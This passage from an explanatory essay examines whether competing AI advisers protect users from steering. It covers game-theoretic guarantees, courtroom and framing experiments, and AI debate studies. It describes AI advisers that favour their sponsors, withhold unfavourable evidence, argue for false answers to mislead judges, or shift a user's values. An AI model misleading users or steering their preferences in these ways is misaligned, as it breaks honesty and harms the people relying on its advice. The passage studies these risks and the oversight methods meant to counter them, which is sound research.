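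Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who asks AI models about treatments. Each model is designed to value the patient's health but also to favor its sponsor's drugs. Suppose there are two drugs, and the objective of each maker's model is the value of the patient's health plus a bonus of b = 0.2 for its maker's drug.

| | Patient's health | Model of A's maker | Model of B's maker | Average of the models |
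|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Drug B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Drug B is better for the patient, but the model from A's maker ranks A higher. The average of the two models' values is 0.1 too high for both drugs, so setting c = −0.1 makes the result equal to the patient's health, and ε is zero. The bonuses don't have to be the same size. If they were 0.3 and 0.1, weights of a quarter and three quarters would add 0.075 to each drug's average.

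If both models favour drug A, their average is 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, the same as each model alone. The best constant is still −0.1, which leaves A overrated and B underrated by 0.1 each, or b/2. No choice of weights reduces this error.

Collina and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the user does almost as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model. If U* is what she could expect from that model, then in any Nash equilibrium (a situation in which no maker would gain by changing its own model alone) she can expect at least

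$$U^* - 2\varepsilon$$

The proof rests on what would happen if one maker switched to an honest model. Suppose doctors prescribe A when B is better. The average of the makers' payoffs follows the patient's health, so an honest model would raise both. At least one maker must therefore gain from being honest. Here it is B's maker, whose payoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 if its model told doctors the truth. So a market that misleads doctors can't be in equilibrium. The bound loses 2ε because the average can be off by ε in each of the two situations the proof compares.

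When both models favour A, 2ε is 0.2, the size of the bonus. A single biased model would also give up at most 0.2 of the patient's health to sell its drug, so adding the second model does not improve the guarantee.

The condition can also fail when no adviser gains from recommending an option. Suppose physiotherapy is worth 0.62 to the patient and neither maker sells it. If patients divide evenly between the drugs, each maker averages 0.65, and neither would gain by having its model recommend physiotherapy. The patients average 0.55 instead of the 0.62 they would get from physiotherapy. The best choice of weights and constant leaves an error of b/4, so the guarantee allows for a loss of up to 0.1. The train that neither travel assistant mentions is another example.

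The models' objectives must also give some weight to the patient's health. If each model aimed only to sell its own drug, the average of their preferences would be the same for both drugs regardless of the patient's health, and the guarantee would offer no protection. Yet the two lawyers cared only about the verdict and still told the judge everything. Collina and colleagues' condition is therefore enough to protect the user, but not always necessary.

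### What the guarantees assume

The proof above covers a user who can consult every model before she decides. It assumes that a perfectly aligned model could teach her exactly which option is best, given everything she and the models know. She would then act on that knowledge no matter whose model supplied it. The proof also assumes that she knows how each model behaves, questions them in the best possible way and draws the right conclusions.

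A further theorem asks less of her. She reports her current estimate of each option's value in every round of conversation, and at the end she chooses by quantal response, a standard model of imperfect choice in which better options are only more likely:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda \mu_a}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda \mu_{a'}}}$$

Here μ_a is her estimate of the value of option a, and λ measures how sharply she distinguishes between options. If two options are worth 0.9 and 0.8 to her and λ is 10, she picks the better one about 73% of the time. Collina and colleagues show that her result then falls short of the best possible by at most 2ε, plus the loss from her imprecise choices, plus an error from what she has failed to learn. The loss from imprecise choices is at most the natural logarithm of the number of options, divided by λ, or about 0.07 here.

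This theorem requires the user's information and the models' information to be substitutes, meaning roughly that each becomes less useful once she has the other. Two blurry photographs of the same street sign are substitutes, but Nora's memory of her father's last weeks and an assistant's knowledge of the legal criteria are not, because she needs both to work out whether he would have qualified.

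The last part of the bound, the error from what the user has failed to learn, shrinks very slowly. With two options, the theorem's formula gives a worst case of about 600 trillion rounds of conversation to reduce one of its main terms to 0.1 with 99% reliability. Real conversations may inform people far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

If the user chooses a single model, Collina and colleagues don't need to assume anything about how information is divided. A hospital, for example, might try every model and sign a contract with whichever serves its patients best. The makers that lose still care what its doctors prescribe, so any maker that would prefer the honest outcome can offer an honest model and win the contract. The hospital again gets at least U* − 2ε. But it must be able to measure how well each model serves it. That is feasible for treatments with known results, but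 Nora can't find out which assistant led earlier voters to vote well.

Economists have found similar effects without the hull condition. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), the user also picks one adviser, and she gets the full benefit of the advisers' information as long as they are even slightly uncertain about each other's preferences. Collina and colleagues point out that this result relies on some chance that an adviser wants exactly what the user wants. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) analyses sellers who compete for a customer by revealing how good their own offers are. Each reveals more as the number of sellers grows, but they reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many sellers.

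All three guarantees of Collina and colleagues also require the makers to respond to each other, and the paper gives an example of what happens when they don't. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each design their evidence as if the judge would hear nobody else. Their goals average out to exactly the judge's. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge convicts by default. The defence lawyer's evidence points to innocence for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. When it does, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and in this example the judge then acquits. Out of 300 defendants, she convicts 100 guilty people and acquits 100 guilty and 100 innocent ones. She is right about 200, the same number as if she had convicted everyone without hearing any evidence.

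This may well describe Nora's position. If each company trains its assistant as though users had no other assistant, consulting both gives her two partial accounts, neither designed to correct the other. Collina and colleagues expect the benefits to become more tangible as developers pay more attention to competition and AI systems get better at strategic reasoning.

### Tests with moral judgements, films and polls

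Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mix of imperfect models can come close to a user's goals. For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, they told a language model acting as the user to judge 1,000 scenarios like an ordinary person relying on gut feeling, then created 100 advisers by rewording those instructions. For MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the average human rating stood in for the user's view, and the advisers were 100 versions of a prompt to rate films like an average viewer. The researchers looked for the weighted average of advisers that best matched the user, then checked it on items they had not used to choose the weights.

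With all 100 advisers, the best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single adviser on ETHICS and about 71% lower on MovieLens. Since that measure squares each error, the typical error fell by roughly 31% and 46%. A simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single adviser. Results were similar with advisers based on six distinct outlooks, including a utilitarian and a legal analyst for the moral scenarios.

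The test on real opinions used OpinionQA, which combines Americans' answers to Pew Research surveys with the answers of nine language models. Each user was a survey respondent, and the researchers averaged results over 50 respondents in each of four surveys. The best mix of models consistently came closer to respondents' answers than the best single model did, and adding models generally reduced the error.

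These results support the claim that a mix can be better aligned than any of its parts, but they don't establish that ε is small. In the theorem, ε is the largest gap over all actions and situations, whereas the tests measure an average gap. Halving a large average error can still leave a large error on the question a particular user cares about.

The advisers in the first two tests were also variants of one model, so they tell us little about rival companies' products. Collina and colleagues do calculate how many models would be enough if every developer aimed at the user's goals and missed at random. To have an error of at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the number of models k must satisfy

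$$k > \frac{\ln(2\,|A|\,|Y|) - \ln \delta}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

where |A| is the number of options and |Y| the number of possible states of the world. For two options, ten states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 335 models. There are far fewer leading developers than that, and the formula assumes that their errors are independent, which is doubtful if models share training data and methods.

In simulated markets, where the user picked one of up to six advisers, she always did at least as well as the 2ε bound predicted. In most cases, going from one adviser to two helped her significantly. But the simulations used small tables of options and payoffs, and the computer found the equilibria, which real companies would have to reach on their own.

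### A single misaligned adviser

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, calculate how much a user can learn from an AI adviser that has no competitors. In their model, the user guesses the answers to n yes-or-no questions and scores a point for each correct guess. The adviser knows all the answers and wants her to guess yes as often as possible. For example, the adviser could be a shopping assistant that knows which of n products are worth buying but wants to sell all of them.

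If R₀ is the score she can expect without advice, her expected score with the adviser is at most

$$\frac{n + R_0}{2}$$

A misaligned adviser can close at most half the gap between the user's score without advice and a perfect score. Since she can always get half the facts right on average alone, the adviser can raise her score by at most 50%.

If the facts are independent, the user gains nothing. The judge in the first example had one fact to guess about each defendant, and she was right 70% of the time with or without the prosecutor's evidence. When the facts are linked, the user can also learn something about one product from evidence about another. In an example with six linked facts, Yachbes and Tardos show that the user's expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9. With a perfectly aligned adviser, she would guess all six correctly.

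These figures assume that when the adviser likes several outcomes equally, she gets the one that suits her best, so she may learn less. But if several models satisfied the hull condition exactly and the other assumptions held, competition would get her everything an aligned adviser could. In theory, then, a second adviser can make a large difference, but only if its interests complement the first one's.

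### When advice changes what the user wants

In all these models, a user who reasons correctly never does worse with an adviser than without one. The judge, for example, did equally well with or without the prosecutor. People who use real assistants can end up worse off, because they may trust weak evidence or fail to notice what is missing. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume a user who forms the right beliefs and acts well on them, and makers who reach an equilibrium that is hard to compute even in simpler settings. They add that the theory may need to change once AI agents adapt over time instead of following fixed rules.

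The guarantee also covers how well the user does, not which option she chooses. With ε = 0.1, she could choose the worse of two options every time and the bound would still hold, if the two differed in value by less than 0.2. If the options in Nora's referendum are that close for her, one market of assistants could lead her to vote yes and another to vote no, and both would satisfy the theorem. The steering effect could be as high as 50 points on the questions people find hardest to decide.

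The larger difficulty is that the theory assumes the user's preferences never change. Kamenica (2019), in a review of Bayesian persuasion, explains that economists usually attribute behaviour to preferences, technology and information. Someone can therefore influence people through incentives such as payments and threats, by making an action easier, or by informing them. The theory of persuasion covers only informing. None of the three methods describes a conversation that changes what a person cares about.

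Suppose Nora gives 60% of the weight to letting dying people choose and 40% to protecting people from pressure. One assistant weighs these 90 to 10 and the other 20 to 80. Mixing four parts of the first with three of the second gives 60 to 40, so her goals lie in the hull. Now suppose that talking about her father moves her to 80 to 20. Those weights also lie in the hull, so the theorem covers Nora both before and after the change, but we can't use it to determine whether she has grown or an assistant has steered her, which is Lang's Anchoring Problem again.

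Changeable preferences also weaken the proof. It relies on a rival responding to a misleading model by telling the user the truth, because the truth will lead her to the decision the rival prefers. If conversation can also change her values, the rival could instead get that decision by shifting her values in its favour. The proof doesn't rule this out, so a user might face two assistants that each try to change what she wants.

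## Evidence from human advocates in courts, politics and groups

The guarantees for competing advisers assume a user who reasons without mistakes. Real people, who do make mistakes, have long made decisions after hearing rival advocates in courts, election campaigns and committees, and researchers have run experiments on all three.

Most of the court experiments compare two systems. In an adversarial system, such as the American one, each side's lawyer gathers and presents the evidence that helps the client. In an inquisitorial system, the judge directs the investigation, and any lawyers are supposed to help the court reach a just result. These experiments therefore compare two partisans with a neutral source. Comparing debate with consultancy is different, because a consultant is a partisan without an opponent.

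### Lawyers with weak cases

In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (1972), John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind gave some participants experience with similar cases that led them to expect a particular verdict. Participants then heard the evidence about a violent fight, either from two opposing speakers or from one person who presented both sides. The expectation influenced them less when they heard two opposing speakers. This is encouraging for someone like Nora, who would come to a second assistant with expectations formed by the first. But the researchers supplied the facts, so the speakers could not search badly or leave things out.

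In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in a criminal case. Adams and Zemp were friends who had gambled heavily together. Zemp knocked Adams to the floor of a tavern and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The only question was whether the stabbing was justified. Each student had five opportunities to buy facts about the case, at a rising price, and then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

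Half the students were partisans, whose pay depended partly on a favourable verdict. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers also told students whether the opposing attorney was partisan or neutral, and controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought favoured that student's side.

Partisans in this experiment gathered more evidence than neutral attorneys only when the evidence was going against them, whereas defenders of the adversarial system argue that partisans gather more. Partisans with a partisan opponent bought 27.5 facts on average when a quarter of the facts helped them, but 17 when three quarters did. Neutral attorneys bought between 19 and 24 regardless of what they found.

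Partisan attorneys told the judge almost nothing that hurt their own side, while neutral attorneys passed on nearly the same mix of facts they had found. Lind and colleagues then paired the students to see what a judge would have received from both attorneys together. The first number in each cell of the table is the share of facts that favoured one side, which in the mixed pairs is the side with the partisan attorney.

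| Attorneys | Facts they found | Facts the judge received |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two neutral | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 25–75 | about 33–67 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 75–25 | 88–12 |
| Two partisans | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two partisans | 25–75 | about 36–64 |

A neutral adviser did not cancel a partisan's slant. When the evidence was balanced, 60% of what the judge received favoured the partisan's side. Moving the partisan to the other side would have cut the first side's share to 40%, so the steering effect on the evidence (half the difference) was 10 points. With the partisan alone, it would have been close to 50 points. With two opposing partisans, what the judge received was balanced again.

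Two partisans did distort the picture when the evidence was uneven, because the one with the weaker case gathered more facts. About a quarter of that attorney's 27.5 facts would be favourable, or 7, compared with three quarters of the opponent's 17, or 13. If each attorney showed only the favourable facts, the judge would see a split of 35% to 65%, which is almost exactly what the judge saw.

Lind and colleagues point out that the weaker side's extra work can be useful when the first facts found are unrepresentative by chance, because it brings the evidence closer to the truth. But if the first facts are an accurate sample, the extra work makes the judge think the case is more evenly balanced than it is. Two partisans also didn't give the judge more information than other pairs did, as every kind of pair presented an average of between 18 and 21 different facts.

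The underdog's advantage may not carry over to AI advocates. Searching takes an AI system little effort, so both sides might look until they ran out of facts, and the judge would then see the true mix. But in a debate, both sides usually have the same limit on what they can say. If each may present ten facts, the judge sees ten against ten whether the full evidence divides 50–50 or 10–90. She has to infer the imbalance from the quality of the facts or rely on one debater to point it out.

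The experiment is also closer to model pluralism than to debate, because the students sat in separate cubicles and never answered each other, and some of the opponents were fictitious. Nobody gave a verdict, so the results show what would reach a judge but not what she would conclude from it. Each condition had only eight or ten students.

The students' opinions of their opponents bear on whether users would notice a slanted assistant. Neutral attorneys rated partisan opponents as less fair than neutral ones when the evidence was balanced or went against the opponent's side, but saw no difference when it supported that side.

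Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that experimental subjects invariably prefer adversarial procedures to inquisitorial ones, whichever system their own country uses. Similarly, users may well prefer a debate between two assistants, whether or not it protects them from being steered.

### Why pay two partisans

The partisans in Lind's experiment searched harder when they were losing because their pay depended partly on the verdict. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) uses this kind of incentive to explain why an organisation might hire two partisans instead of one neutral investigator.

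Suppose a city council has to choose between building a tram, building a bus lane and doing nothing. Searching for evidence in favor of either project takes $100 worth of effort and turns up good evidence 40% of the time. If only one project has good evidence behind it, the council builds that one. If both do or neither does, it builds nothing. The council can't see how hard anyone has searched, so it can only pay a bonus when it decides to build something.

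A single investigator who looks into one project earns the bonus 40% of the time. If he looks into both, he earns it when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The second search raises his chance by only 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $1,250 to justify the extra $100 of effort. At that bonus, he can expect $600 for $200 of effort.

Now suppose the council hires one advocate for each project and pays her only if it builds hers. Each advocate wins 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6), so a bonus of about $417 covers her effort. The council gets both searches for an expected $200. In general, if a search costs K and succeeds with probability x, the smallest bonuses that work are

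$$\text{one investigator: } \frac{K}{x(1-2x)} \qquad\qquad \text{each advocate: } \frac{K}{x(1-x)}$$

When x is a half or more, no bonus will persuade the single investigator to do the second search, because he would lose his reward if he found evidence for both projects. He also has a reason to be dishonest, since if he does find evidence for both, he gets paid only if he hides the evidence for one.

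The first part of this argument is weaker for AI systems, because a developer can read a log of everything an assistant looked up and so could reward a single assistant for searching both sides. The second part still applies to any assistant whose training or business model rewards it when the user makes a decision. A shopping assistant that earns money only when someone buys has no incentive to report evidence that would leave the shopper undecided. Nora can't read the logs, so from her position an assistant is much like the council's investigator.

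### Unequal knowledge, money and duties

An opponent can expose a hidden fact only if it has some idea of where to look. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek, 2000) compared how well the two procedures brought hidden information to light. The inquisitorial procedure did better when only one party knew the fact, but the adversarial one did better when the other party also had some relevant information.

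Two AI systems trained on much the same public sources resemble the second situation when they argue about published evidence, and the first when one has private information, such as which companies have paid for placement.

Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used their data to test Hyun Song Shin's (1998) hypothesis that adversarial and inquisitorial systems would respond differently, and in a predictable way, when nobody reveals the decisive fact. Shin showed that a judge facing two biased parties can draw better conclusions by placing the burden of proof on the better informed one, because if that side can't prove its case, the case is probably weak. A user could apply the same rule to two assistants and be stricter with the more capable one, but she would need to know which one that was.

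Unequal wealth causes a similar problem. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds in a theoretical model that the adversarial system always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. The inquisitorial system may still be better because the state controls all spending on investigation. In an adversarial system, private wealth limits what each side can spend, which can lead to large inequalities.

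In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) model what a judge learns from each system. An inquisitorial judge in effect averages the evidence, while an adversarial judge compares the most favourable piece each party found. They conclude that neither system is better in general. Their model of the adversarial judge also shows how unequal effort can steer a judge. Suppose a court has to value a damaged house, and each expert estimate is off by up to $10,000 in either direction, with all errors equally likely. The owner submits his highest estimate, the insurer submits its lowest, and the court takes the midpoint.

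If each side collects five estimates, the owner's highest is on average about $6,700 too high and the insurer's lowest about $6,700 too low, so the midpoint is right on average. If the owner collects fifty and the insurer still collects five, the owner's highest is on average about $9,600 too high, and the midpoint rises by about $1,500. If the insurer collects fifty instead, the midpoint falls by the same amount. This happens even though all the estimates are genuine and each side presents only one. Equal speaking time therefore doesn't give two AI advocates the same chance, because the one that can search more widely will have better material. A court could correct for the difference if it knew how many estimates each side had collected.

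Lawyers also work under duties that an AI advocate lacks unless its developer builds them in. Under the American professional code that Lind and colleagues cite, a lawyer should represent a client "zealously within the bounds of the law". Courts can punish lawyers who present evidence they know to be false, and can strike out improper evidence. The law students could hide facts but could not invent them. Language models do invent facts and sources, and nobody enforces the rules when a user talks to two of them at home.

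Letting each side question the other won't necessarily fill this gap. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model two parties who choose what evidence to disclose, after which one can cross-examine the other to persuade the court that the other withheld something. In their model, cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse unless there are suitable safeguards. The same might happen in an AI debate, since Bob can hint that Alice is hiding something whether or not she is.

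Surprisingly few experiments have compared the two systems. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) found four, all of which measured how well the procedures revealed information and produced accurate decisions. These studies took the disputes as given, so they left out costs, settlement and deterrence. Deterrence also matters for AI, since Collina and colleagues' guarantee depends on how companies respond to their rivals. Experiments that give two advocates a fixed case can't show whether companies respond as the guarantee requires.

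### Competing frames in politics

Opponents in a political campaign often make their own points without answering each other's. In a referendum on assisted dying, one side might emphasise personal choice and the other the protection of vulnerable people, and both may be telling the truth. Political scientists call the consideration that a message emphasises its frame.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing frames in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They first asked one set of people how persuasive each frame was and sorted the frames into strong and weak. For a plan to manage urban growth, protecting open space was a strong argument in favour and the economic cost was a strong argument against. Other people, both adults and college students, then read different combinations of frames, from one side or both and sometimes with a frame repeated, before giving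 their opinions on the urban growth plan or on whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally.

Chong and Druckman found that equally strong opposing frames tended to cancel each other out, but a strong frame generally had more influence than a weak one. They concluded that competition changes the influence of framing but doesn't eliminate it, and that a frame's quality matters more than how often people encounter it.

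A strong frame in this sense is one that people find persuasive, whether or not it offers a better reason. One side can therefore have an advantage in winning people over that doesn't come from being right. A story about one suffering patient may persuade more people than a statistic about pressure on thousands, even if the statistic ought to count for more. Mill's demand for equal talent on both sides would not remove that advantage, because one of two equally skilled advocates can still have more persuasive material.

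One side can have a persuasive advantage without anyone steering the audience. If the case for personal choice is simply easier to make, that side would benefit whoever ran the debate. The advantage becomes steering when someone decides which side gets the strong frame, for example by giving one AI debater a brief that leaves out its best argument. Human campaigns probably often leave out their own best argument by choosing a poor message. Two capable AI systems might do better, since each would probably find its side's strongest frame, and Chong and Druckman found that frames tended to cancel in that case.

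The finding about repetition is also fairly good news, because it suggests that an AI advocate can't win just by repeating its message, even though it can write far more than a person. But an advocate that can write a hundred different messages can test them and keep the most persuasive. Volume would then help it find a stronger frame, and an opponent that couldn't test its messages in the same way would have trouble keeping up.

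Timing can also undo the balance. In a later study, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that when days or weeks separate competing messages, most people give too much weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one has faded. In their first study, people received the competing frames together, as in a debate. Someone who consults two assistants on different evenings hears them separately, so Nora's vote might depend on which one she spoke to last.

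### Assigned and sincere dissent

Mill preferred an opponent who believes the case to a devil's advocate, someone who argues against a group at its request, and social psychologists have tested that preference in groups. The usual reason for appointing one is that groups whose members all agree tend to settle too early on their first idea.

Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of a dissenter's sincerity. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people shared her preference for a low award. A third person, B, either agreed or argued for a high award. When B disagreed, participants learned either that this was B's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both conditions because the researchers had written them in advance.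 Participants then listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted how many were the participant's own and how many paraphrased the case or other people's comments.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison with sincere dissent, the devil's advocate mostly led people to strengthen their original view. Sincere dissent had been found to make people reconsider. Participants in that study hadn't known what the devil's advocate really thought, so Nemeth and colleagues added versions in which participants knew that she privately agreed or disagreed with the position she was arguing. They also measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people came up with, and sincere dissenters did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate.

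The most surprising of these results is that having the role of devil's advocate seems to have weakened people's influence even when they really held the view they were arguing. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that someone who truly believes something different stimulates your own thinking, and that you can't really argue with a person who is pretending.

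Researchers who study AI debate usually assign each system a side, so their debaters resemble devil's advocates. A user who knows this may treat the exchange as an exercise and become surer of what she already believed. Telling her that one of the systems would have chosen its side anyway might not help much. Model pluralism looks better on this count, because nobody tells a rival company's assistant which side to take. But a lean that comes from training isn't obviously a belief, and some users may assume that no AI system means what it says. The arguments in the first experiment were identical, so any difference in the results must have come from what people thought of the speaker, and they could think quite differently about AI speakers.

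These studies also measured people's thinking rather than how easily they could be steered. People who produce more ideas of their own are plausibly harder to steer, but nobody in these experiments tried to push the same group one way and then the other.

People assigned to argue a side can come to believe in it over time. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), an article on American legal procedure, argues that playing an adversarial role distorts how legal actors interpret evidence and shifts their beliefs toward that role. Something like this may have happened to Lind's law students. Partisans who faced another partisan passed on slightly more facts that hurt their own side than those who faced a neutral attorney, and the researchers suspected that these students had misread some of those facts as helpful. Students who overestimated how much of the evidence favoured them also tended to present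 a less one-sided selection, with a correlation of −0.60. Growing conviction may make a human advocate more persuasive, but it also makes her worse at judging her own evidence.

The form of assigned disagreement matters too. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared two methods in 25 groups working on a complicated planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, who criticises a plan, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which a second plan built on opposing assumptions competes with the first. The devil's advocate groups produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. An AI opponent that only looks for flaws in another system's answer is closer to the devil's advocate, and one that defends a rival answer is closer to dialectical inquiry. The study had no sincere dissenters, so it doesn't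 show whether either method makes up for what assigned dissent loses.

A developer could try to get the benefit of sincere disagreement by not telling users that it assigned the sides. This might work if the effect depends on what listeners believe about the speaker. But users would be responding to a conviction the developer made up, and many would object if they found out, so the procedure would fail the disclosure test.

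## Experiments with known answers: two opposing AIs against one

AI researchers have compared one partisan adviser with two opposing ones, which the courtroom studies did not do. They mostly use questions with known answers, so they can easily count how often people answer correctly under each arrangement. Few researchers have measured steering, but one study published enough detail to calculate how far a single AI adviser moved people.

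### Debates about a story

The earliest experiments found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired freelance writers to read science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each writer argued for one of two answers to a question about the story, sometimes the wrong one, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose it. Judges had the full story and 90 seconds to answer. Some saw only the story, some also saw short extracts that the writers on each side had chosen, and some saw the extracts and the arguments.

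Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the extracts. Adding the arguments did not clearly help, and a quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments didn't help because the writers hadn't replied to each other. But in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added a round of counterarguments, and judges still did about equally well with or without the arguments.

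Michael and colleagues then tested judges who never read the story. The debaters, most of them students on New York University's debate team, had the full text and could quote up to 250 characters of it per turn. The software highlighted these quotes so that the judge knew they were genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after a consultancy. The debates were 68% as long as the consultancies.

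Their analysis of the mistakes explains why a second adviser helped. In 52% of the errors after a consultancy, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from the judge, much as Lind's partisan law students left out unfavourable facts. An opponent who has read the same story can quote the passage that a consultant leaves out. The most common problem after a debate, found in 46% of errors, was that the honest debater had missed a good argument or piece of evidence. In a third of errors after a debate, the judge had stopped it too early.

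The 74% figure also limits how much the single consultant can have steered people. If judges were right every time the consultant argued for the true answer, they would have to be right 48% of the time when he argued against it to average 74% over an even mix of the two. Half the difference between 100% and 48% is 26 points, so the steering effect can't have been larger than that.

When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, they found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggest that GPT-4 may not have been good enough at deceiving people as a consultant or at arguing as a debater. With the more skilled human debaters, accuracy was higher after debates and lower after consultancies than it was with GPT-4. If that pattern holds, a second adviser becomes more useful as AI systems become more persuasive. But the evidence for it is a comparison between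 a group of students and one model from 2023. The researchers also added consultancy partway through collecting their data, so the conditions weren't perfectly matched.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) staged debates between language models about stories the judge couldn't see. Carro and colleagues, reviewing this work, report that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that optimising the debaters to be persuasive made the judges even more accurate.

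Much of this success depends on hiding the evidence from the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than checking arguments. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones on several kinds of task, including mathematics and coding. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller where nothing was hidden. Whether debate beat having the judge answer without advisers depended on the task. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate could make a judge less accurate if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

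Nora can look up the law on assisted dying herself, so a second assistant may add little that she couldn't check. But she is unlikely to read forty studies of how assisted dying has worked abroad, so there she depends on what her assistants mention, much as Michael's judges depended on the debaters' quotes.

### Judges who already have a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) note that human judges reached up to 88% accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates. Those debates were about the plots of old science fiction stories, which few people have strong feelings about, so Rahman and colleagues asked whether debate would still help people who already had beliefs about the topic.

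The judges were 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They had to decide whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had checked all 121 claims against scientific articles. GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite, played either both debaters or a single consultant who argued for the true answer half the time. Each session had three rounds, and judges could ask questions. They gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after each session.

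After 448 sessions of each kind, these were the shares of correct answers:

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The gains reported in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, are the differences in final accuracy between debate and a single consultant. Half of the 15.2 points came from the consultant making mainstream judges less accurate. The 4.7-point difference for sceptical judges could easily be due to chance.

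Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. Those who started out unsure were most at risk. Among judges who were right at first but rated their confidence at 40 or below, 40.7% gave up the right answer after a consultancy, compared with 11.8% after a debate.

Judges were also overconfident after both debates and consultancies, but less so after debates. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability someone gives an answer and the result (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy, so their confidence after talking to a single adviser was a worse guide to the truth than always saying 50%.

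### How far the single adviser moved people

Rahman and colleagues don't report a steering effect, but readers can calculate one from their table of consultancy results, which splits the sessions by whether the consultant was right and whether the judge already agreed.

The consultant argued for the true answer in 218 sessions. In 135 of them the judge had started out right, and 89.6% stayed right. In the other 83 the judge had started out wrong, and 74.7% switched. That makes 121 + 62 = 183 correct answers, or 84%. The consultant argued against the truth in 230 sessions. Of the 140 judges who started out right, 49.3% held on to their answer, and of the 90 who started out wrong, 18.9% ended up right anyway. That makes 69 + 17 = 86 correct answers, or 37%. The steering effect is half the difference:

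$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(83.9\% - 37.4\%) \approx 23 \text{ points}$$

The margin of error would be about 4 points either way if the sessions were independent, but it is somewhat larger because each judge took part in several sessions.

The same calculation works for each group of judges:

| Judges | Right when the consultant argued for the truth | Right when the consultant argued against it | Steering effect |
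|---|---|---|---|
| All | 84% | 37% | 23 points |
| Mainstream beliefs | 86% | 29% | 29 points |
| Sceptical beliefs | 82% | 47% | 17 points |

Before the consultant said anything, about 62% of the judges assigned to an honest consultant were right, as were about 61% of those assigned to a dishonest one. The honest consultant therefore raised accuracy by 22 points and the dishonest one lowered it by 23, so GPT-4o was about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. A consultant has no opponent to refute its false claims. When the same model argued both sides in the debates, the true side came out ahead.

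Sceptical judges were harder to mislead than mainstream judges, but followed an honest consultant almost as readily. It isn't clear why. Sceptical judges may have had more practice at doubting official-sounding claims, or mainstream judges may have put more trust in an adviser that cited scientific papers. With only 34 people in each group, the difference may not appear in a larger study.

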